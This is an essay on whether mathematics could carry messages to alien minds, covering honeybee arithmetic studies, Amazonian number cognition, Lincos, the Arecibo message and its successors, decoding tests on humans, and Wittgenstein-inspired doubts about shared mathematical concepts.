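Even if every mind discovers counting, it may not discover the rest of mathematics. Addition is repeated counting, since a + (b + 1) is the number after a + b. Multiplication is repeated addition, since a × (b + 1) is a × b plus a. But a machine that only lengthens a string never adds or multiplies. To get from counting to multiplication, a mind has to treat an operation as something it can reuse inside another operation. Minsky thinks that any general intelligence must be able to do this, because otherwise it could not think about its own thoughts. He sees the same ability in how human languages put one clause inside another.

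How far a mind develops arithmetic affects what it can express. In 1929 the logician Mojżesz Presburger studied an arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and proved that a mechanical procedure can settle every question in it. That language is too weak to define the prime numbers. Adding multiplication makes primes easy to define, but then no mechanical procedure can settle every question. Two civilisations could therefore agree about counting and addition and still have very different mathematics.

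Minsky conceded that his arguments might hold only for fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings are still concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world, and that we might not understand what more advanced beings care about. He hoped such beings would at least keep some way of tracking the space and time they use, which could serve as a kind of universal currency. He also listed other ideas that might be almost as universal as arithmetic, such as utility and linear approximation, but he and Bobrow found none of them in their search.

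This concession matters because the societies we are likely to hear from may be very old. Lemarchand (2008) points out in *Counting on Beauty* that only long-lived societies would have the patience for an interstellar dialogue. Such a society might long ago have passed the stage that Minsky's argument covers.

### The argument from radio

A second route to shared mathematics depends on what a partner can build, regardless of how its mind first developed. At the Byurakan conference in 1971, the astronomer Lev Gindilis described interstellar communication as a game in which both players want to succeed but cannot agree on a plan. In the passage Whyte quotes, Gindilis says they can still coordinate because neither of them designed the link between them. Interstellar gas and planetary atmospheres affect some wavelengths more than others, and both sides can study these effects to work out which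 wavelengths are best.

Jill Tarter, the longtime director of the SETI Institute, wrote in 2001 that for the purposes of the search, intelligence is the ability to build a transmitter, since that is what astronomers can detect.

Gindilis's conclusion was about wavelengths. Whyte takes the further step to mathematics, arguing that people could not have built radio telescopes without geometry and that it seems just as implausible that anyone else could have built them without some mathematics. Lemarchand uses similar reasoning against the worry that human and alien science might be incommensurable, meaning so different in their methods and concepts that neither side could understand the other's. His example of such a difference is the word "mass", which has different meanings in Newton's physics and Einstein's. He answers, much as Tarter does, that only aliens who can build transmitters matter.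 The example is also less worrying than it sounds, because engineers would build the same dish using either concept of mass.

Designing that dish takes some mathematics. Hydrogen's signal at 1420 megahertz has a wavelength of about 21 centimetres, which an engineer can find by dividing the speed of light by the frequency. The dish's surface has to follow a particular curve to within a small fraction of that length, and the wavelength divided by the dish's width determines how finely the telescope can separate two sources in the sky. This requires measurement, ratios and geometry, but not prime numbers. The radio argument therefore makes it likely that a partner can measure and calculate, but it gives less reason to expect that the partner knows the number theory that message designers often rely on.

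The argument does not guarantee even that much. A reviewer of Whyte's paper suggested that some species might sense radio waves naturally, as we see light. Whyte replies that we could then only hope they were interested in number theory. Engineers can also build things that work before anyone can fully explain why. Marconi sent a radio signal across the Atlantic in 1901, before anyone knew about the ionosphere, which made the transmission possible. But he still had to measure and calculate to build his equipment.

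### What honeybees can do with numbers

Researchers can test whether animals with brains very different from ours have anything like arithmetic. *The Social Relevance of Numbers*, a 2025 review, describes the early, misleading case of Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do sums in the early 1900s by tapping the answers with his hoof. He actually kept tapping until he noticed small cues that people gave unintentionally.

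Honeybees have become a favourite test case because they are so distant from us and have fewer than a million neurons. *Counting insects* (Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which bees learned to find food after a certain number of landmarks. In a field study, most bees went by the distance they had flown, but a clear minority searched near the landmark that matched the number they had learned. In a laboratory experiment, bees could count at most four landmarks, but they could still do so when the landmarks looked different.

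Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees*, used cards showing one to six shapes to train some bees to choose the card with more shapes and others the card with fewer. The researchers then offered a blank card, and the bees trained to choose fewer shapes tended to pick it, as if they placed zero below one.

The same group later tested arithmetic in *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* (Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues, 2019). A bee entered a Y-shaped maze and saw a card with one to five shapes. Blue shapes meant she should add one, and yellow shapes meant she should subtract one. She then flew into a second chamber and chose between two cards. The right card gave her sugar water, and the wrong one gave her bitter quinine.

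The experimenters tried to rule out easier strategies. After three yellow shapes, for example, the right card had two shapes and the wrong card might have one, three or four, so always picking the smaller number would not work. The total area of the shapes was also the same on every card. Over 100 trials, the 14 bees' average success rate rose from 50 to 80 per cent. The researchers found no consistent moment of insight, though they had expected each bee to improve suddenly once she grasped the rule.

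Each bee then made ten choices in each of four tests, in which the sample showed a number of shapes that no training sample had shown. The bees chose correctly between 64 and 72 per cent of the time, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Honey bees can do simple arithmetic after little schooling*. In the test with the lowest score, they made about 90 correct choices out of 140, compared with the 70 expected from guessing. Howard and colleagues do not claim that bees can do more complex arithmetic.

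Howard and the physicist Andrew Greentree, who worked on these studies, later suggested with colleagues in the journal *Leonardo* that if both bees and humans can do mathematics, it might be the basis of a universal language. They explain in Monash Lens' *Can we use bees as a model of intelligent alien life* that the ancestors of bees and humans diverged more than 600 million years ago, so bees can stand in for an alien mind in a thought experiment. They add that adding and subtracting one would in theory let bees represent every natural number, though different species might develop different approaches to mathematics, like dialects.

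Minsky's A-machines add one to their own last result, without end, whereas the bees took only one step from a card in front of them. The bees' sense of number also seems to weaken quickly as numbers grow. In *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee* (Gross, Pahl and colleagues, 2009), bees could tell two shapes from three and three from four, but not four from five or even four from six. Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues found in *Surpassing the subitizing threshold* that bees can do better when training punishes mistakes as well as rewarding success, but there is still no sign that they have a way of counting that could go on forever.

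The bees may not have used number. MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, trained 20 honeybees on the cards from the zero experiment. Cards with more shapes usually also had a greater total edge length, a wider spread and a higher spatial frequency (more changes between dark and light). When tested with new shapes, the bees followed the learned rule in 71 per cent of their choices.

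The researchers then separated number from the other cues. When every card had two shapes, the bees had no numerical reason to prefer one card, but about two-thirds of their choices followed the other cues. When cards with two shapes had more edge, spread and spatial frequency than cards with three, about 63 per cent of choices followed those cues rather than number. A model with only nine neurons, which responded to spatial frequency and could not count, also reproduced the zero result. A blank card has no edges, no spread and no changes between dark and light, so it ranks lowest on all these measures.

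Howard and several of her colleagues joined Zanon, Vallortigara and others in a reply, *Stimuli that fit* (2026), which argues that the earlier analysis left out the low spatial frequencies that matter most to bees' vision. After recalculating the cards' properties to match what a bee can see, they concluded that spatial frequency did not drive the bees' choices and that the bees were responding to number. Apimondia's *Honey Bees Math Skills* (2026), an interview about the study, makes the more modest claim that some of the proposed visual explanations are insufficient. Even if spatial frequency had no effect, MaBouDi's bees still preferred two shapes to three when edge length and spread favoured the card with two. The dispute about spatial frequency therefore does not settle whether bees can use number, or whether they prefer easier cues when these are available.

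MaBouDi's model also bears on the sparseness principle. In a small network of neurons, the easiest way to choose the larger of two groups may be to compare rough amounts without counting. MaBouDi and colleagues suggest that a sense of magnitude may be more basic than a sense of number. If so, evolution's first solution to many everyday problems would resemble arithmetic without being identical to it. Minsky thought a simple search would not find anything like that.

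Another problem with treating trained animals as evidence of convergence is that people chose the colours, the rewards and the rule. The experiments can show that bees can learn a numerical rule, but not that they would have arrived at it themselves. Wild animals provide better evidence. According to *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense*, a 2026 review, chimpanzees, hyenas and lionesses decide whether to attack a rival group largely by whether they outnumber it. Nobody taught them to do this, although a rough comparison of group sizes would be enough.

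The same review looks for the origins of numerical ability in conserved biological mechanisms, which different species have kept from common ancestors. To the extent that bees and humans share such mechanisms, their agreement partly reflects common ancestry, so it is weaker evidence about minds from another planet.

### People with few number words

People who grow up without a counting system provide a different kind of test, because they have the same brains as everyone else. The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have words that the psychologist Peter Gordon took to mean roughly one, two and many. For *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), he asked Pirahã adults to lay out as many objects as he had shown them. They did well with up to two or three, but made more mistakes as the numbers grew. Their answers stayed roughly in proportion to the right ones, so they were estimating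 rather than guessing.

Michael Frank, Daniel Everett and colleagues returned to the question in *Number as a Cognitive Technology* (2008). They showed Pirahã speakers spools of thread and asked how many there were. As the number of spools increased from one, speakers used the supposed word for "one" for a single spool. As it decreased from ten, some used the same word for as many as six, so it probably means something like "a few". The speakers could match large groups of objects exactly while both groups were in view, but made mistakes when they had to match a hidden group from memory. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora (2012) found mistakes in another village even when the objects stayed in view. They suggested that the people in the 2008 study may have done better because some had already learned about numbers.

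The Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, have number words up to about five. Pierre Pica, Cathy Lemer and colleagues tested them for *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (2004). Speakers also used the word for five, which can mean "a handful", for six to nine dots. They could compare clouds of up to 80 dots, and judge the sum of two clouds, about as well as a French control group. But when they watched dots go into a can and some come out, and had to say exactly how many were left, they began to fail once the starting number was above about four.

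These studies count against a strong form of Minsky's view that any intelligent mind finds exact arithmetic by itself. The Pirahã and Mundurukú have rich languages and solve hard problems every day, but many of them do without exact large numbers. Like people who can count, they have a good sense of rough quantity, and nothing suggests that they could not learn to count. Frank and his colleagues conclude that number words are a technology for remembering exact quantities and comparing them across time and space.

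If exact counting is a technology, it should appear where people have a use for it. Mesopotamian scribes had no contact with the Maya, yet both wrote large numbers with signs whose value depends on their place. The scribes worked in base sixty, unlike the Maya, but their sums agree. This is evidence of convergence, though only among humans. A civilisation that builds radio telescopes needs exact numbers at least as much as a Maya astronomer did, so it is much more likely to have them than an intelligent species that builds nothing.

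## The view that mathematics can carry a message to any intelligence

Even if the recipient of a signal can count exactly and calculate, a sender who wants to talk about anything other than numbers has to explain it using numbers, without showing objects or answering questions. The usual plan is a self-interpreting message, which uses what the recipient already knows to teach the signs for everything else. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton wrote about the problem in 1896, and in 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published a book-length solution, a language called Lincos.

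### The first lessons of Lincos

Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*, consists of radio signals of different lengths and wavelengths, with pauses for punctuation. Freudenthal (1980), in *Towards a Cosmic Language*, first imagines opening with sums. The sender transmits four pulses, an unknown sign, two pulses, another unknown sign and six pulses. If numerals stand for the pulses, and POF and RIK for the signs, two such lines look like this:

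- 4 POF 2 RIK 6
- 2 POF 1 RIK 3

A reader could take POF to mean "plus" and RIK to mean "equals", or POF to mean "equals" and RIK to mean "subtracted from". On the second reading, the first line says "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6". More examples would not show which reading is right, because every correct sum is also correct on the second reading.

Freudenthal's remedy is to teach one sign at a time. The sender starts with lines like "4 RIK 4", and brings in POF only when the meaning of RIK is clear. Even these lines leave some doubt, because every true equation would still be true if RIK meant "is no greater than". Bruno Bassi, in *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* (1992), describes how the Lincos book provides the contrast needed to rule this out. It starts with lines such as "5 > 3", continues with "3 < 5", and only then introduces the equals sign. A reader who sees a different sign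 for each case will probably guess that "=" is for equal numbers only.

The guess is reasonable, but the examples alone are not enough to establish it, as with the lamp and its three switches. The reader also has to assume that the sender is trying to be helpful. According to the open texture argument, no set of examples can settle how a concept applies in every future case.

Freudenthal next replaces the pulses with binary numerals, since he sees no reason to expect beings on other planets to have ten fingers. To teach variables, the sender transmits 4 + 3 > 2 + 3, then 4 + 13 > 2 + 13, then 4 + 1 > 2 + 1, and then 4 + a > 2 + a. Freudenthal introduces a sign for "implies" through pairs of formulas in which the second always follows from the first, and "and so on" through fractions whose digits repeat forever. A question is an equation with a sign in front that marks the unknown, so "?x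 x + 2 = 7" means "Which number plus 2 equals 7?"

Freudenthal deliberately left out any formal definition of the natural numbers, such as Dedekind's three conditions, and taught by example throughout. Bassi estimates that a reader who finishes the mathematical chapter knows about as much as a first-year student of logic.

The second chapter of Lincos moves from mathematics to time. The sender transmits an unknown word, a long dash, the equals sign, another unknown word and a number. After several dashes of different lengths, the reader can notice that the number is always proportional to the length of the dash and conclude that the words mean "duration" and "second". This step carries unusually little risk of misunderstanding because the message includes the dash itself, which the reader can measure.

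Human behaviour is much harder to teach this way, so Freudenthal teaches it through a radio play whose characters talk about mathematics. In one scene, Ha asks Hb to solve 4x = 10. Hb answers 10/4, and Ha replies "Mal". Hb tries 1/4 and hears "Mal" again, then 5/2 and hears "Ben". The first answer was true, but the fraction was not in lowest terms. The reader should learn from many such scenes that "Ben" and "Mal" express approval and disapproval, which differ from truth and falsehood.

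But "Ben" also comes at the end of the exchange, so it might mean "finished", and "Mal" might mean "continue". A scene in which Ha gives up after a wrong answer would rule this out. Freudenthal includes many scenes to prevent such misunderstandings, but he has to anticipate each misunderstanding because he gets no feedback from the reader.

Later scenes introduce knowing, promising and being polite. They also introduce a character called Ba, who belongs to the class "animal" because he can perceive events but cannot speak or count. In one game, the players take turns to add a number from one to ten, and whoever passes a hundred wins. The fourth chapter returns to physics. It defines distance by how long a message takes to travel, and uses the speed of light and the wavelengths that hydrogen emits to fix the unit of length.

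Freudenthal estimated that he needed several hundred pages to teach about 200 words outside mathematics and logic. He planned further chapters on matter, the Earth and life, but Bassi believes he never wrote them.

Freudenthal assumed that readers of Lincos would have mental abilities like ours, though perhaps very different bodies, and did not claim that it would work for any possible mind. Bassi adds that they need an intuitive grasp of arithmetic and of pauses, and a language of their own that handles context and implication much as human languages do. A species whose members shared all their thoughts might follow the arithmetic in the radio play but never work out why Ha has to ask Hb anything.

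### Decoding the Arecibo message

Frank Drake's 1974 message is far shorter than Lincos and uses a picture instead of lessons. The Arecibo telescope sent it towards M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away, during a ceremony for the telescope's upgrade. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011) calls it more a demonstration of human technology than a real attempt to communicate, since a reply would take another 25,000 years. The message is still a good test of what a reader could work out from it.

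The reader would detect a signal that switches between two frequencies, at ten characters per second, for nearly three minutes. Writing 0 for one frequency and 1 for the other gives a string of 1679 digits. Because 1679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, the digits fill only two rectangles, apart from a single row or column. Rows of 73 digits look like a jumble, but rows of 23 form a picture. Factoring leads to these row lengths only if the reader records the exact number of digits. Someone who missed one digit would count 1678, which is 2 × 839, and someone who picked up an extra one would count 1680, which allows 38 different row lengths.

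The top of the picture shows the numbers from one to ten in binary, written in columns. A square at the foot of each column marks where the number starts. Six appears as filled, filled, empty, from top to bottom, above its marker. There are only three squares above each marker, so the fourth digit of eight, nine and ten goes into the next column. A patient reader could work this out, because the numbers come in order and only one way of reading them makes each number one more than the last.

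The next row of symbols moves from mathematics to chemistry. It contains 1, 6, 7, 8 and 15, the atomic numbers of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus. These elements make up DNA, but the message has no sign for "element". The groups of five numbers that follow describe the parts of DNA by how many atoms of each element they contain. The group 7, 5, 0, 1, 0 means seven hydrogen atoms, five carbon, no nitrogen, one oxygen and no phosphorus. A chemist might recognise the pattern, but would still have to realise that this is a sugar as it occurs inside DNA. On its own, the sugar has ten hydrogen atoms and four oxygen.

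The lower part of the picture shows a double helix, a human, the Solar System and the telescope. The number 14 beside the human is the person's height in wavelengths of the signal. Each wavelength is 12.6 centimetres, so the person is about 1.76 metres tall. Another number beside the human gives the world's population, about 4.293 billion. The number inside the helix, about 4.294 billion, was an overestimate of the number of pairs of chemical letters in human DNA. Neither of these two large numbers has a label, and a reader could easily take them for measurements of the same thing.

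Drake also shifted the third planet out of line to mark it as our home. Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth’s First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50* reports that a graduate student, Richard Isaacman, suggested the shift. National Geographic reports that Isaacman wanted readers to see which planet had inhabitants. People who have used maps with a marked location may understand the shift at once, but a reader can't work out its meaning from the arithmetic.

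### Finding the layout without primes

Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, found a way to recover a picture's layout without factoring anything. If someone cuts a picture's digits into rows of the wrong length, each row starts in the wrong place and the shapes break up. The right length should therefore give the arrangement with the most structure, which means the lowest complexity. The method has three steps:

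1. Choose a row length and cut the string into rows. If the last few digits do not fit, leave them out, up to 1 per cent of the total.
2. Divide the picture into blocks of four by four squares, look up the complexity of each block in a table, and combine the results.
3. Repeat this for other row lengths and look for sudden drops in complexity.

The table comes from a much larger version of Minsky and Bobrow's search through small Turing machines. A block counts as simple if many small machines print it.

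For the Arecibo message, the complexity drops at the correct row length of 23. Zenil and colleagues then replaced digits at random. Replacing 3 per cent of the digits, which changed about 1.5 per cent of them, left a small drop at 23, but the drop disappeared with more noise. When they enlarged the picture so that each square became 36 identical squares, the method still worked with about 30 per cent of the squares changed. Readers cannot enlarge the picture like this before they know its layout, so the sender would have to include the repetition.

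The method was less reliable on other pictures. In a set of six, the correct row length ranked first in four cases and among the top three in all of them. In another 102 photographs and drawings, the correct length gave the lowest complexity in about 80 per cent of cases. Zenil and colleagues picked out every correct answer by combining three measures of complexity, but they fitted that rule to the same pictures and warn that it may not work on others.

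They describe the method as independent of any particular computer or programming language. But the invariance theorem gives little assurance for blocks of only 16 squares, so the choice of machines behind the table could still matter. The method also requires that the sender drew something with regular shapes. It is useful for finding the kinds of pictures people draw, and it may well work for other kinds.

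A recipient could work out the layout of the Arecibo message and still not understand its images. Zenil and colleagues say that the images depend almost entirely on human visual conventions, and that their meaning would be practically impossible to recognise without some human context. They also warn against sending the digits of pi, another popular idea. A stream of these digits with no marked beginning or end would look random, and a natural process might produce pi without any intelligence.

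### What later designers changed

The Canadian scientists Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas combined pictures with lessons in the style of Lincos for the Cosmic Call transmissions, sent in 1999 and 2003 from a radar telescope at Evpatoria in Crimea. The 1999 version had 23 pages of 127 × 127 bits. Because 127 is prime, the bits of a page can form only one rectangle, a square, and a reader who fills it by columns instead of rows gets a mirror image. The first page shows numbers as groups of dots, in binary and as digits, so the reader can compare all three. The designers chose symbols that would remain recognisable if noise changed some of their bits.

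Later pages use these symbols for algebra, geometry, atoms and the Solar System. Dutil and Dumas taught a sign for the unknown in an equation and used it again on the last page to ask readers about themselves. A reader who has solved the equations may recognise the sign, but must still realise that this time the senders do not know the answers and want a reply.

Carl DeVito and the linguist Richard Oehrle used chemistry as the main common ground between sender and reader. They assumed that readers could count, knew the chemical elements, and understood melting, boiling and the behaviour of gases. After teaching numbers, the sender can list the elements in order and use them to define units. For example, 12 grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10^23 atoms, so readers who know which element is carbon can work out how much a gram is by using their own carbon.

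DeVito believes that the natural numbers exist independently of us, but that the rest of mathematics may exist only in human minds. He thinks we could still teach all of it to any beings who can count, because mathematicians can build it from the natural numbers. That construction also needs ideas such as sets and functions, which a reader who can only count does not have. A message could try to teach these ideas, as Lincos does, but a reader who can count might still fail to learn them.

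Paul Fitzpatrick's CosmicOS is a message for the reader to run as a computer program. It has only four basic symbols, for zero, one, an opening bracket and a closing bracket. The brackets separate the numbers and show which numbers each operation applies to. The message first introduces simple operations and then uses them to define more complicated ones, such as a function that subtracts one from a number.

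Readers can test their interpretation of the message by running it. If they have confused addition with multiplication, their results will soon disagree with those in the message. They can also change a program's input and see what happens without waiting years for a reply, though the sender never finds out what they have understood. To convey ideas beyond mathematics, Fitzpatrick uses small simulated worlds in which characters move between rooms. A reader might run such a simulation perfectly and never realise that the characters represent living beings.

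In 2022, Jonathan Jiang of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and his colleagues proposed an updated Arecibo message called Beacon in the Galaxy. As Esposito and Fionda (2024) summarise it in *A Geometric Framework for Interstellar Discourse on Fundamental Physical Structures*, the message begins with mathematics and physics, then covers the chemistry of life. It then gives the Solar System's position relative to known star clusters, together with the date, because the stars move. Pictures of the Solar System, the Earth's surface and people follow, along with an invitation to reply.

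The table shows where each of these designs first depends on something outside mathematics.

| Design | First step outside mathematics | What the reader has to realise |
|---|---|---|
| Lincos | A dash and its duration | The number measures the dash |
| Arecibo message | The list 1, 6, 7, 8, 15 | The numbers stand for chemical elements |
| Cosmic Call | Atoms and physical units | A symbol can name a thing as well as a number |
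| DeVito and Oehrle | The chemical elements | The list matches the elements in the reader's own laboratory |
| CosmicOS | Characters in a simulated world | The characters represent living beings |
| Beacon in the Galaxy | Particles and the hydrogen atom | The numbers describe matter |

Most of these first steps lead to physics or chemistry, where readers can check their guesses by measuring a dash or looking up the properties of hydrogen. But they have no such way to check whether "Ben" means approval or whether a row of symbols is an invitation.

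The philosopher Paolo Musso (2001), in *Analogy as a Tool to Communicate Abstract Concepts in SETI*, suggests using analogy to get from sums to morality. He borrows a lesson from *Contact* in which sums are labelled correct or incorrect, and adds a sign for "similar". He then shows pictures of good and bad behaviour, gives each its own label, and states that the first label is similar to "correct" and the second to "incorrect". But things can be similar in many ways, and a reader without a moral sense could not tell which similarity he meant. Musso claims only that the method seems at first sight to work.

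Designers also disagree about how much to send. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* argues that a more complex message is probably harder to decode. Musso thinks a message should be either very short or enormous, because readers with radio telescopes already know basic science. A medium-sized message would tell them nothing new, but a whole encyclopaedia with a dictionary attached might. Both arguments have some force, since a longer message contains more to misunderstand but also gives readers more chances to notice their mistakes.

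Two recent proposals try to rely less on human biology or human writing. *The Last Arecibo Message* (2024) has 5,513 bits (37 × 149) and replaces information about our biology with more mathematics and astronomy. Esposito and Fionda would send symbols for the geometry behind modern physics, using empty brackets and arrows instead of letters. They hope to impress an advanced civilisation with original thinking. But their language has no equals sign and shows no calculations, so readers would have few ways to check their guesses. Esposito and Fionda also admit that it assumes something like human vision.

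### Tests on human readers

Drake tested an early version of his message on the attendees of a small 1961 conference about extraterrestrial intelligence. He posted them a string of 551 digits (19 × 29) and asked what it meant. His letter, quoted in BBC Science Focus' *Alien contact*, introduced the string as "a hypothetical message received from outer space". Laid out correctly, the digits showed a human, the Solar System, and atoms of carbon and oxygen.

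Heller (2017) reports in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* that Drake's message had nine recipients and only one answered. The engineer Bernard Oliver replied with a string of his own that formed a picture of a martini glass with an olive in it. His joke proves that he had found the layout, but not that he had understood everything in Drake's picture. About a year later, an electronics engineer who had seen the message in a magazine for amateur codebreakers decoded it. The test was very small, and those who did not answer may have been busy. But the recipients were experts who knew Drake's interests, so the result gives little reason to expect that strangers would find such a message easy.

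Michael Busch and Rachel Reddick gave a message to a few decrypters for *Testing SETI Message Designs* (2009). The astronomer René Heller ran a much larger test in 2016. He posted 1,902,341 digits on social media, as if they had come from a star 50 light-years away, and asked six questions about the senders, such as how tall they were and how long they lived. The number of digits is 7 × 359 × 757, so the digits form seven pages. The first page is a frame, the second counts from 0 to 756, and the third lists the first 757 prime numbers. The other four contain pictures, each with one number for length and one for time.

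The fourth page shows a wave, which readers could use to work out the units. They knew the signal's wavelength, 66.3 centimetres, so they could match it to the page's number for length. The corresponding number on the alien's page was about 3.7 times as large, which made the alien 2.45 metres tall. The unit of time was more ambiguous. Heller meant the number beside the wave to stand for the signal's 50-year journey, but many people took it for the wave's period. The corresponding number beside the alien was 3.6 times as large, so the alien lives for 180 years on Heller's reading and about eight nanoseconds on the other.

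Heller received 305 responses, including questions, insults and requests for hints, and 66 of them contained the correct solution. He estimates that about half the solvers worked independently and that the rest had help from online discussions. He offered three hints, which revealed the prime factors and the fact that the message was a set of pictures.

The result shows that people with no special training in such messages can decode one, but Heller's questions told them to look for a height and a lifetime. He accepts that without the questions they might not have known what the numbers described. Most of the solvers lived in Western Europe or on the east coast of North America, and many had degrees in science, so they had a lot in common with the sender. He also notes that a real message might have several equally plausible interpretations, with nobody to say which is correct.

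The message in the project A Sign in Space included much less help for its readers. In May 2023, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted the message, which the artist Daniela de Paulis and her colleagues had designed, and three radio telescopes on Earth recorded it. Volunteers took about ten days to extract it from the raw data and found a black picture with clusters of white dots. For the next year, nobody could say what the picture showed.

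In June 2024, Ken Chaffin and his daughter Keli found the answer. They treated the picture as the starting pattern of a cellular automaton that runs on a two-dimensional grid instead of a single row. After thousands of steps, the dots formed diagrams of five amino acids, which are building blocks of proteins. These solvers, too, could tell they had succeeded, because scattered dots are very unlikely to form five correct molecules by accident.

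The meaning of the five amino acids was still an open question. They could be a description of the senders' bodies, a question about ours, a gift of knowledge or a warning. De Paulis invited the public to interpret them, and people offered many different ideas. They were all human, knew what an amino acid was and could discuss the problem with one another. They agreed about the chemistry, but they couldn't tell from the molecules which idea about the message's purpose was right.

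## The view that mathematical truth is universal but mathematical concepts are not

The people who puzzled over the five amino acids had decoded the message correctly but still did not know what its senders wanted. Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion if it could talk is about much the same problem, although many readers have taken it as a claim about translation. Other arguments inspired by his work go further and hold that even the mathematics in a message may depend on how its senders lived.

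### What Wittgenstein meant by the lion

In *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, Schroeder (2018) uses Wittgenstein's manuscripts to work out what he meant by his remark about the lion. In an early draft, Wittgenstein added that the lion puzzles us because of how it behaves. In a later one, he added that even if someone expressed everything "within him", we would not necessarily understand him. He was arguing against the idea that understanding people means seeing what goes on in their minds. Schroeder gives the example of a male lion that takes over a pride, which may kill the cubs his predecessor fathered. We would find this no less strange if the lion announced his plan beforehand. In a nearby remark, Wittgenstein describes a traveller who has mastered a foreign country's language but cannot understand its people.

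On this reading, the remark is not about zoology, and it does not imply that nobody could learn a lion's language, as the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock thought it did. Schroeder replies that, for Wittgenstein, noises we could never learn to understand would not count as a language, which is close to Davidson's view. If Schroeder is right, we could translate what the lion said about the cubs and check whether he had counted them correctly. The remark therefore gives us reason to doubt that sharing arithmetic, or even a whole language, would be enough for two species to understand each other's behaviour, but not to doubt that they could share arithmetic.

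### True everywhere but not used everywhere

The philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin holds in *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that mathematics can be universally true without arising everywhere. He bases this view on Wittgenstein's 1939 lectures. Wittgenstein held that nothing that happens will ever make us call a mathematical statement false, but that "you wouldn't use this calculation if things were different". Mathematics is useful for talking to another species only if that species also has it in its "tool kit".

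Wittgenstein supported this view with invented societies. In one, people sell timber by the area of ground it covers, regardless of how high they stack it. A pile that covers four square metres might cost four coins. Restacked half as high, the same planks cover eight square metres and cost eight coins. People who trade like this may never need to calculate a volume.

The example is harder to imagine than it looks. Anyone could buy tall piles, spread them out and sell them for twice the price, so we have to explain why nobody does. Perhaps these people do not care about profit, but then we have to explain why they charge for timber at all. De Bruin admits that each small difference forces us to change much more of the culture, and that we may end up with only the suggestion of a different society. He therefore also argues from our own history. Arithmetic grew out of activities like sharing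 nuts, and geometry out of dividing land. Creatures that never shared or divided anything would have had less reason to develop either.

Some mathematics did not begin with a practical need. Wilson (2004) points out in *Mathematics for aliens* that mathematicians worked out non-Euclidean geometry before anyone knew that relativity would require it. But its inventors were trying to understand Euclid's geometry, which does have practical roots, so the example only shows that mathematics can develop beyond its practical origins. The argument from radio is a better reply to de Bruin. A species cannot easily design a radio telescope without measuring and calculating, whatever its early life was like.

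De Bruin concludes that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence is really a search for extraterrestrial human beings. That is too strong, since a species could measure wavelengths as we do and differ from us in almost everything else. His argument is more convincing for minds that have never built anything, and it gives a good reason not to define intelligence by mathematical ability.

De Bruin also argues that mathematics is not a language. He considers a message in two parts, the first of which teaches signs for things like "planet" and "star". The receivers are supposed to apply these signs to their own planetary system, and then use them to read a description of ours in the second part. But they would need another key to tell them that the first part is a key, and that they should compare it with their planets and not with a helium atom. That key would also need a key, and so on.

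This regress affects any message, whether in mathematics, pictures or music, so no message can guarantee that its reader will interpret it correctly. Readers can still guess correctly, as Ken and Keli Chaffin did when they ran the picture of white dots as a cellular automaton without any key. Wittgenstein thought that people escape the regress by learning to use words rather than by finding a final interpretation. A one-way signal offers fewer chances to learn by use, although CosmicOS is meant to provide some by giving its readers programs to run.

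### Concepts with open texture

Whyte argues that communication could fail even with extraterrestrials who are as similar to us as possible. Her argument uses an idea that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. Suppose you see a cat, stroke it and hear it purr, and later it grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. The ordinary concept of a cat doesn't settle whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, because nobody had such a case in mind when they learned to use the word. Waismann called this open texture.

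In a case of open texture, as Shapiro (2025) defines it, neither the established use of a word nor any fact about the object determines whether the word applies, so people have to decide. This differs from vagueness, where disputed cases are common, such as whether a salmon-coloured shirt is pink or orange. The concept of a cat, by contrast, works well until something unexpected happens. Open texture also differs from ordinary ignorance, as with the lamp and its three switches, where one more observation would show what the lamp does at a new setting. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not always separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge.

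Waismann thought that mathematical concepts were typically closed, but the philosopher Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) suggests otherwise. The book is a classroom dialogue based on the history of a theorem about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Leonhard Euler noticed in the eighteenth century that a polyhedron's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. The students test this on stranger and stranger solids.

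| Solid | Corners | Edges | Faces | Corners − edges + faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Picture frame with four bevelled sides | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Kepler's "urchin", with 12 star-shaped faces that cross one another | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| The same urchin, with 60 triangular faces | 32 | 90 | 60 | 2 |

One could respond that the theorem is false, or that a picture frame is not a polyhedron and so is not a counterexample. The urchin is another problem, because whether it fits Euler's formula depends on what counts as a face. Mathematicians could not settle these questions by looking up what Euclid or Euler had written, so they had to choose a definition. Whyte infers that mathematical concepts depend on the decisions of hundreds of people over hundreds of years.

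Modern mathematicians are much more careful with their definitions than earlier ones were. Shapiro and Roberts (2021), in *Open Texture and Mathematics*, link mathematics' resistance to open texture to the importance of rigorous proof. The conference abstract *The Problem of Open Texture in Mathematics* (SOPhiA, 2024) describes Lakatos's view that formal proofs use completely closed concepts, while the less formal reasoning before and after them does not. A definition can close a concept in this way, but someone still has to choose the definition.

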